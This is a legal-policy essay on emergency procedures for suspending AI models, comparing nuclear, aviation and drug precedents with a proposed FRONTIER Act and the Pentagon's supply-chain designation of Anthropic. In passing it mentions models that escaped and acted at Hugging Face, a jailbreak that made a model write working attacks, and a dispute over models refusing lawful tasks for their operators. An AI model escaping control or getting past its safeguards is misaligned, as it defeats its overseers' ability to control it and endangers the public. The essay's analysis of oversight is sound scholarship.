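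Under *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), an inspector who destroyed good poultry had to pay for it. Today federal officials are immune from most such suits, and Congress has kept the government's own immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment. If officials suspend a safe model by mistake, the developer will get the model back but probably no money. A suspended model, unlike destroyed poultry, still exists, but it loses value every week it is off the market. A prompt hearing therefore matters more to the developer than it did to the poultry's owner.

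Massachusetts suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The state suspended Donald Montrym's licence this way in 1976, although a court had already dismissed the criminal charge. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension by five votes to four in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979). Chief Justice Warren Burger emphasised that the facts were simple, that a police officer had seen them, and that a driver who handed in the licence could get a hearing the same day. He also thought that a right to a hearing before suspension would encourage drivers to refuse the test and then delay the suspension.

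The Court decided *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) on the same day. New York's racing officials had suspended John Barchi, a harness-horse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. He protested his innocence and passed two lie-detector tests. The justices accepted that officials could act on the test result before a full hearing, partly because the officials had told Barchi about it and let him respond informally. But New York law set no date for the later hearing and then gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. Justice White found that the state had little or no interest in that delay, and Barchi won on this point.

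The Court has accepted a much longer wait when an independent body had already examined the accusation. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), federal regulators had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him. The statute gave them 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The justices upheld the statute, partly because the indictment showed that the suspension was not baseless.

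A regulator with stronger evidence can therefore defend a longer wait before the hearing. Government testers who have run a jailbreak themselves and watched the model write a working attack are in much the same position as the police officer who saw an arrested driver refuse the breath test. A forecast that a model might help someone attack a power grid next year depends far more on judgment, and no grand jury has examined it. A regulator that acts on such a forecast, or on a report from a rival company, should expect a court to insist on a quick hearing.

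### Reactors, aircraft and drugs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* (2026), the order must explain why it takes effect immediately. The licence holder has 20 days to answer under oath and to demand a hearing. It can also ask a licensing judge to lift the immediate effect while the main case continues, arguing that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must reply within five days, and the judge generally has to rule within 15.

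The licence holder has to produce evidence first, but the staff must persuade the judge that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) describes adequate evidence as reliable, probative and substantial evidence that need not amount to a preponderance. The staff can therefore win at this stage even if the judge thinks they are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The judge may not suspend the order while considering the motion, and a ruling for the licence holder has no effect until the commissioners have reviewed it.

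The NRC took a week to prepare the best-known use of the power. On 24 March 1987 one of its regional offices heard that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. An investigator spent the weekend interviewing staff, and according to a later NRC memorandum, those interviews established an immediate safety concern. The NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) records that on 31 March the agency ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

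No part of the reactor had failed. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explained that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the owner would run the plant safely, because operators had been inattentive and managers had not dealt with it. The commission did not allow a restart until April 1989, after the owner had described changes that the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported as radical. An emergency order can therefore last two years, because it takes much longer to show that managers have changed than to show that they need to. A developer accused of a careless safety culture, rather than of a particular flaw, would face the same problem.

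The NRC rarely goes this far. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 73 serious enforcement actions, and none was a suspension or revocation. Fifty-four were notices of violation without a fine, and 14 were notices with fines totalling only $188,000. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2025, when 56 of 71 actions were notices without a fine. The agency has many milder measures, and most licence holders correct their own violations.

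An immediate order can still do lasting harm if the main hearing is slow. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, accusing him of knowingly helping to submit false information. Prosecutors also charged him, and the NRC case was put on hold for the criminal case. A jury convicted him, but it may have found only that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, and the NRC's rule did not cover deliberate avoidance. The licensing judges lifted the ban in August 2009, after he had served more than three and a half years of it. Geisen had a right to a quick challenge to the order's immediate effect but had not used it. Any developer under criminal investigation should expect officials to ask for a similar delay, which is a strong reason to use the quick challenge while it is available.

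Pilots, airlines and aircraft designs all need certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A holder who appeals against a suspension or revocation normally keeps the certificate until the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, has ruled. If the FAA declares an emergency, the holder loses the certificate immediately and has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether the emergency is real. The Board must answer that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

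Congress added the five-day ruling in 2000, after pilots complained that the FAA was treating old accusations as emergencies. A 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, gave them some support. It found that the FAA had used emergency orders in about 3% of the enforcement cases it closed between 1990 and 1997, or roughly 500 a year. In about half of those, the FAA issued the order four months or more after learning of the violation. An official who can wait that long could usually have spent a week of that time hearing the pilot. This is true even if, as the FAA could argue, investigations take time and an unqualified pilot is dangerous however long it takes to prove it.

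The FAA has also suspended the approval of a whole aircraft type, which is the closest precedent for taking an AI model off the market. On 25 May 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. On 6 June the FAA suspended the aircraft's design certificate by emergency order and barred foreign airlines from flying their DC-10s in the United States. It restored the certificate 37 days later, on 13 July. Two years later, long after the foreign airlines' DC-10s were flying again, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the airlines. It held that barring their aircraft had broken a treaty, since their own governments had found them airworthy.

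Drug law has the most tightly limited emergency power of the three. Only the health secretary can use it, and the secretary cannot delegate it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The secretary must find an "imminent hazard to the public health", give the manufacturer prompt notice and offer it an expedited hearing. The power dates from 1962 but appears to have been used only once, in July 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood.

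Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. Some of them sued, and a federal judge upheld the order in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). Califano had considered how severe and how likely the harm would be before the ordinary procedure could finish, whether stopping the drug suddenly would hurt patients, whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder step would protect the public. An AI statute could adopt this test almost unchanged. It would require the official to consider the harm expected in the time a normal hearing would take, and the effect of a suspension on users who rely on the model, such as hospitals.

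The ordinary procedure for phenformin ended in November 1978, sixteen months after Califano acted. Other cases have taken longer. In October 2020 FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit, and the agency withdrew it in April 2023. Few frontier models stay ahead of their rivals for even a quarter of that time. If the ordinary way of stopping a model took two and a half years, officials would have to treat every serious problem as an emergency or leave it alone. An ordinary procedure that takes weeks would therefore help reduce the overuse of emergency powers.

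| | Nuclear licences | Aviation certificates | Drug approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ruling on whether the emergency is real | Generally within 15 days | Within 5 days of the request | No fixed time |
| Decision on the whole case | No fixed time | Within 60 days | No fixed time |
| Who rules | Licensing judges, then the commission | A separate agency | The health department |
| Automatic expiry of the order | None | None | None |
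| Use | None in the 2024 figures | About 500 a year in the 1990s | Once |

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put an expiry date on every order, which none of these systems does. It is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral in July to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. In September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 1 December Politico was reporting that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help to build their successors. None affects the emergency power in section 8, so the July text is still the best guide to what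 Congress might enact.

In the version of the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce can begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses that term for a present or impending danger of a disaster above a certain size. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official, and does not have to finish a technical assessment first.

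Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, an opportunity to cure and a chance to be heard, unless "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses" them. The Secretary must then serve a written explanation with the order. This exception is wider than it looks because every order under section 8 already depends on an imminent risk, so the finding that supports the order also partly supports skipping the notice. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly got by telephone might be enough. A drafter could set a minimum of 48 hours.

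The order must describe with reasonable particularity what creates the danger, set a timetable for compliance and give the criteria for lifting the order. If corrective action by the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe that action too, although the Secretary can still act when no repair is known. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

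Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers any modified version of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This stops a developer from slightly changing the model and releasing it under a new name. But developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one model might also stop work on its successor, even if the successor would be safe. The developer should ask for an exception at the start.

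The developer has ten days after receiving the order to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The bill does not define that phrase. If courts borrowed the NRC's meaning, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not. That standard is reasonable for a temporary order, which is how the NRC uses it, because the reactor's owner also gets a hearing on the full case. Under section 8 the developer gets only one hearing, after which the Secretary can make a written finding and issue a final order on the same record. The bill should either raise the standard for a final order or give the developer another hearing before any renewal.

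A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift any part of the order that the danger no longer justifies, and must lift the whole order once the developer meets its stated criteria. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Lutnick had no such duty in June, and Anthropic made several commitments before he lifted the controls. Under section 8, the company could have argued that its repair was enough without those commitments.

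### Working the calendar

The table shows how these deadlines interact. Its last column applies them to Commerce's order of 12 June 2026, which actually kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, until 1 July.

| Days after the order | What happens | From 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it | 12 June |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy of the order and its basis | 15 June |
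| 10 | Last day to apply for a hearing | 22 June |
| 14 | Answer due on a request to lift the order, if made on day 0 | 26 June |
| 30 | Hearing decision due, if the developer applied on day 0 | 12 July |
| 37 | The order lapses if that decision came on day 30 and no final order followed | 19 July |
| 40 | Hearing decision due, if the developer applied on day 10 | 22 July |
| 45 | Last possible day of a provisional order | 27 July |
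| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless renewed | 25 October |

The provisional order ends seven days after the hearing decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. A developer that applies at once can therefore limit the order to 37 days, while one that uses its full ten days to apply may have to wait all 45. The Secretary has a good incentive to decide on time, because the provisional order lapses by day 45 and the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the application.

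Anthropic would have had Fable 5 back eleven days before the earliest hearing decision was due, so, like Barchi, it would have served its whole suspension before anyone had to rule on it. Asking for the order to be lifted would have been quicker, but that request goes to the Secretary and need not involve a hearing.

The bill would still have helped in June, mostly through the disclosures it required from the Secretary. Anthropic would have received a description of the danger and of any repair that would remove it, along with Amazon's report if Commerce had relied on it. A written charge that matched what officials were asking for might have shortened the shutdown by some days, though the company still needed time to train and test its new classifier. But the bill could also have made things worse, because it would have let a Secretary who wanted to keep the model off the market do so for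 45 days without a final finding.

No court could have shortened that period on ordinary legal grounds, because Section 8 bars judges from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until a final order has replaced it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes court review but leaves out this wait. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling. The order normally stays in force while the case is pending.

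A worse gap arises if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, because the developer may then never get ordinary review. An official could shut down a model for six weeks on thin evidence, let the order expire the day before a court could review it, and never have to justify it to a judge. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, so this would work only once for each accusation, but once would usually be enough for the official's purpose.

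The bill preserves constitutional claims, but only those against section 8 itself or against the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. A developer could argue immediately that Congress may not postpone review in this way. But a developer claiming that the Secretary had punished it for criticising the government would be challenging one misuse of a valid power, and the clause may not cover that. Judges dislike reading statutes as barring constitutional claims, so some might hear the case anyway. Congress could settle the matter by adding the words "or that an order violates the Constitution".

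The 45 days would probably survive a challenge, since the Supreme Court accepted 90 days in the Iowa banker's case. But a grand jury had indicted the banker, while here no similar independent body is involved and the Secretary would be judging the Secretary's own order. The simplest improvement is to copy the aviation rule and have someone outside Commerce decide within five days whether there is an emergency. In June, that ruling could have come by the 17th, 14 days before the shutdown ended.

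### Orders that rest on another ground

Section 8 would be the only route for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, and this rule would bind every federal official, including the president. Officials could not rely on an older statute unless it expressly mentioned section 8. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately, whereas a developer claiming that officials had misused section 8 would have to wait 45 days.

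An order that really rested on export grounds would fall outside the clause. Suppose Commerce had evidence that a Chinese military laboratory was using Fable 5 through false accounts, and ordered Anthropic to block foreign customers until it could identify them. No disaster would be expected, and export law is meant for such cases. Anthropic would have none of section 8's protections and few of the usual grounds for judicial review.

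Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave that kind of reason, so Anthropic would have had to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The negotiations would have helped Anthropic because they were about a jailbreak, and officials restored the model after a repair to its safeguards that did nothing to verify anyone's nationality. That would be odd if officials had mainly feared diversion to foreign armies. But the answer is uncertain, because a jailbroken model in the hands of a foreign intelligence service could be both an export problem and a catastrophe.

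The clause also leaves out smaller dangers, which is harder to justify because the developer of a less dangerous model would have weaker protection. The bill restricts only action based on an *imminent catastrophic* risk. If officials said that a model might cause $500 million in damage, half the bill's threshold, they could look for another statute that let them stop it without giving notice, meeting a burden of proof or setting an expiry date. Few statutes would give officials that power, but in June Commerce found one that almost nobody had expected.

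Officials could also get around the clause through informal pressure. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release, which seems broad enough to include a request like the one that preceded OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6. But a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue over it. Congress could make the clause much harder to avoid by applying section 8's timetable to any federal order that takes a released model away from most of its customers, whatever reason officials give. This would not change the power to block particular foreign buyers.

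### Making emergencies hard to declare and easy to end

OpenAI's escaped models are the most vivid example of why regulators may need to act quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) compared what they did at Hugging Face to "a string of white-collar felonies". Models like these can do a great deal in the ten days that a notice period might take, and officials cannot recall an attack program once a user has copied it. In a case like this, a regulator that has to prove its case before acting will usually act too late.

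Officials who have the power to act quickly may also hesitate. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. It already had the legal power to act sooner, and stricter conditions for emergency orders would have given its officials another reason to wait.

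Officials should sometimes act on weak evidence because the possible harm is so large, even though most such orders will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 45-day shutdown costs the developer and its customers $3 billion and might prevent an attack that would cost $100 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 3%. At a 5% chance the official should order it, although 19 out of 20 such orders will have prevented no attack.

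If a review could end a mistaken order after five days, the order would cost only about $330 million, and it would make sense to suspend a licence even when the chance of harm was as low as 0.33%. A quick later hearing therefore serves safety advocates as well as industry, because officials can act sooner and on less evidence when a mistake costs less.

The case against easy emergencies starts with the four-month-old "emergencies" at the FAA. Officials prefer a procedure that wins at once to one that requires them to argue first, and they will stretch the word to get it. They also gain bargaining power, as they did over Anthropic in June. The Atlantic Council argued after that episode that Congress should set a higher bar for orders against widely used commercial products. Its proposal has three elements:

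- The executive branch would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm".
- The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive it within 48 hours.
- The order would expire after 30 days unless renewed with new evidence.

The shorter deadlines improve on section 8, which allows three days to notify Congress and lets orders expire after 45. Sending the order to the intelligence committees, which section 8 would not do, also makes sense because much of the evidence about foreign governments' use of a model will be secret. But requiring ongoing harm is too strict. Officials could not act on a jailbreak that anyone could use until somebody had been hurt, and they could not have grounded the 737 MAX between its two crashes. Section 8's test covers future harm, which an emergency power should be used to prevent.

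Requiring new evidence for renewal would also let the order lapse when a developer refuses to repair a known flaw, even though the old evidence still showed the danger. Section 8 handles this better by requiring a new finding on current facts, which could rest partly on old tests that officials have repeated.

Neither rule guarantees that an emergency will end. Since 1976, national emergencies in the United States have lapsed after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Renewal becomes a habit when the person who signs it loses nothing by doing so and needs nobody else's agreement. The FRONTIER Act would let the same Secretary renew a final order indefinitely, 90 days at a time, and a court could set aside a renewal only if it was unreasonable or unlawful.

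A limit on the total length of suspension would be firmer. Congress could allow one provisional order and one final order, together lasting at most 135 days under the present text, and then require the government to begin an ordinary proceeding or allow the model back into use. Four and a half months is enough time to hold a full hearing on the danger.

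## Secret evidence, the decision-maker and review by a court

A full hearing does a developer little good if officials keep their evidence secret, or if the accusing official also decides the case. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began months before the shutdown of Fable 5, is the best recent test of how far US courts will intervene. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A judge in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

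The two designations kept Claude, Anthropic's family of models, out of defence work. They did not revoke a licence, and Anthropic could still sell to other customers. A government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to decide who may do business at all, so a developer that lost its licence would in some ways have a stronger case than Anthropic had.

### From a contract dispute to a designation

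In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

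At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The Pentagon produced its only risk analysis, a four-page memo, on the next working day. Hegseth signed the designations the following day.

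The two statutes differ in whom they cover and in how much warning a supplier gets.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Notice and a chance to respond first | Not required | Required, unless an urgent national security interest demands immediate action |
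| Notice afterwards | Not required | As soon as practicable, if officials delayed it |
| Finding that milder measures are not reasonably available | Required, in writing | Required, in writing |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost, 25 September |

Section 4713 protects a supplier better on paper, but Anthropic lost under it and won under the statute that promised no notice at all.

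### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin first considered the retaliation claim. A company that claims the government punished it for its speech must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have, not merely could have, done the same without the speech.

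Hegseth himself supplied some of the best evidence when he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" in the post announcing the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memo, said the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and praised its work, and nobody had recorded a worry about sabotage until the dispute became public.

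She also asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not say yes or no.

Courts usually give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors, weighing that speech against its needs as an employer or customer. Lin held that this softer test did not apply because Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract, though she thought Anthropic would win under it anyway. Revoking a licence is even further from an ordinary buying decision, so a court should apply the stricter test there too. Drafters could provide that a developer's public statements, lobbying and lawsuits are never grounds for revocation, and require the official to certify that none of these influenced the decision. A dishonest official would still sign, but any email contradicting the certificate would be strong evidence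 against the order.

Lin found that Anthropic had lost a form of liberty protected by due process, because officials had both branded it an adversary and taken away its legal right to compete for federal work. She did not decide whether its contracts were property. She then applied the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

The risk of error was high because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access, alter or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers did not dispute this and stopped relying on Michael's claim. If officials had written to Anthropic about the worry beforehand, its engineers could have corrected the mistake in a day or two.

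Lin found no urgency that excused skipping that step. Officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group would otherwise move it. The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might tamper with future versions of Claude, but the Pentagon decides when to install those. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

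Lin also held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252, because Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage and the company had stated its terms openly. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin declined their request to assume that he had not meant what he posted.

### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

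The government's argument is strongest from a commander's point of view, because armed forces have to know that a system will do what they order. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it had refused some requests from government users. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas military operation. On this view, a supplier that can write its own policy into military software has a veto over lawful orders, however good its intentions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

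Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted most of this in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks fits those words, whatever the trainer's motive. He said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), he relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The government's retreat on remote access therefore made no difference.

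Katsas also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was reasonably available. He thought the Pentagon could choose a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. He doubted that the label had done the company much harm, since its reported valuation had passed $900 billion.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, under this reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a supply-chain risk, because it could also "deny" the government the use of its product.

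The majority held that a hearing after the exclusion satisfied due process because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Katsas wrote that the department had promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. "Promptly" seems generous, because according to the company's opening brief (Anthropic, 2026), a determination dated 3 March reached it on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

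The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety and excluded it only after it refused the contract term. The timing supports the majority's view, but it does not explain why Michael's memo counted the company's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She thought the majority had left contractors to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking a national security label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

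Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or by the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists the company's four objections: the reading of the statute, the missing notice, a conflict with the court's own due process rulings, and the evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

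### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the difference lies in the statutes. One uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", while section 4713 uses "any person" and "manipulate", so an honest supplier with inconvenient terms could fall outside the first statute but within section 4713. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but said that section 4713 did not require one.

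The courts were also reviewing different acts. Lin was reviewing the two social media posts as well as the section 3252 designation, and the posts contained the most hostile language and the widest ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713.

Lin saw no emergency, while the majority accepted Hegseth's written finding of an urgent national security interest. The majority's view is weaker, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and could have used one week of them to hear the company. It could also have paused new installations while Anthropic replied, which would have answered the possible objection that, during a war, officials needed to stop new systems from depending on Claude at once.

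They also disagreed about what to do when officials skip a required step. Lin refused to assume that a proper process would have changed nothing. The majority, as quoted in Anthropic's rehearing petition, found that earlier process "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". An official who has publicly called a decision final, as Hegseth did, can always make that argument. If courts accept it, officials who have already made up their minds will have the least reason to give notice.

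### What officials must show the company

The D.C. Circuit set the main rule on notice in security cases in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, in and near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which checks foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Barack Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had met committee officials and answered their questions, but they never told it what evidence they had.

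The court ruled for Ralls in an opinion by Judge Henderson. Ralls owned property under state law, so due process entitled it to notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. Officials did not have to disclose classified evidence. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. The government also argued that Ralls had taken the risk by buying the projects without first asking for approval. The court did not accept that Ralls had lost its right to a fair procedure by doing so, which should reassure a developer that releases a model before officials have looked at it.

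The same court applied the rule on 18 August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies. According to Lin's order, the court found that the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically shut it out of some government contracts. Without a particular need for speed, the Pentagon therefore had to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and let it answer in writing before deciding. The court refused to assume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

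Five weeks later, two of the court's judges accepted nearly the opposite argument about Anthropic. The cases may be distinguishable because Hegseth had made a formal finding of urgency. But the two rulings are hard to reconcile on harmlessness, and that conflict is probably Anthropic's best argument for a rehearing.

A company can also lose a licence on evidence that it never sees. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American certificates after security officials judged them a threat. The pilots received the unclassified material, and the judges read the rest in private. The pilots were foreigners living abroad, which weakened their claim to constitutional protection. An American developer could expect somewhat more protection, but judges would probably still rely on classified evidence that the developer couldn't see.

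### Special advocates

A judge who reads secret evidence alone hears only the government's account of it. Britain has tried to improve on this since 1997 by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue against it on behalf of the person it concerns. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008, after its Supreme Court found that secret hearings about deporting suspected terrorists were unfair.

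The main weakness of using special advocates is that once they have seen the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the client without permission. The European Court of Human Rights held in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) that the client must at least learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

This weakness would matter a great deal for AI. The company's engineers could spot the Pentagon's error about remote access to Claude at once, but an outside lawyer might easily miss it. A statute should therefore let officials withhold the source of an allegation but not its technical content. They could hide how they learned that a foreign laboratory was using a model, but they should have to tell the developer what they believe the model did, which version did it and how.

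If a developer has employees with security clearance, showing them the evidence may work better than appointing a special advocate. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, so officials could probably have shown even classified evidence to some of its staff. That proved unnecessary, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket. Relying on cleared employees has drawbacks, however. Vetting the company took eighteen months, which is far too long to wait after an order, and officials can withdraw a clearance from a company they distrust. An AI regulator should clear a few independent lawyers and engineers in advance and let a developer choose among them.

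### The official who decides

US law lets one agency investigate a licence holder and then judge the case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining the two jobs did not by itself make the board biased. A challenger has to show more, such as that a decision-maker has a financial stake in the outcome or a closed mind.

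In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act bars staff who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide it, but the bar does not apply to the head of the agency. A Commerce Secretary who ordered a suspension could therefore appoint the hearing officer, receive that officer's recommendation and make the final decision. Even a scrupulous hearing officer would know that the accusation came from the Secretary.

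The Pentagon did not maintain even a modest separation of roles. Its own regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had moved assessments of AI risk to his office, but Lin held that the Pentagon had broken its own rule. Negotiators naturally resent the other side's bargaining tactics, and in his memo Michael treated several of Anthropic's as security risks.

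Congress could borrow hearing judges from another agency, or assign them by lot, so that the agency bringing the case does not choose them. It could also send disputes to a separate body, as it does for pilots with the National Transportation Safety Board, but such a body's independence from the president is not secure. By statute the president may remove the Board's members only for specified faults, such as neglect of duty, but Trump dismissed one in May 2025 despite that limit. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, government lawyers argued that the Constitution lets a president remove the heads of such agencies at will. A drafter should plan for a reviewer whom the president can dismiss.

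That matters most when the president has already taken a side, as Trump had four days before Hegseth signed the designations. No hearing officer in the executive branch could have ruled for Anthropic without contradicting him. Federal judges keep their jobs for life, so Congress could return to its 1920 rule for dams and make the government prove its case to a judge before permanently revoking a licence. Judges know less than regulators about AI models, but they can appoint experts. A permanent revocation can usually wait a few weeks once a temporary order has removed the danger.

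### What a court looks at

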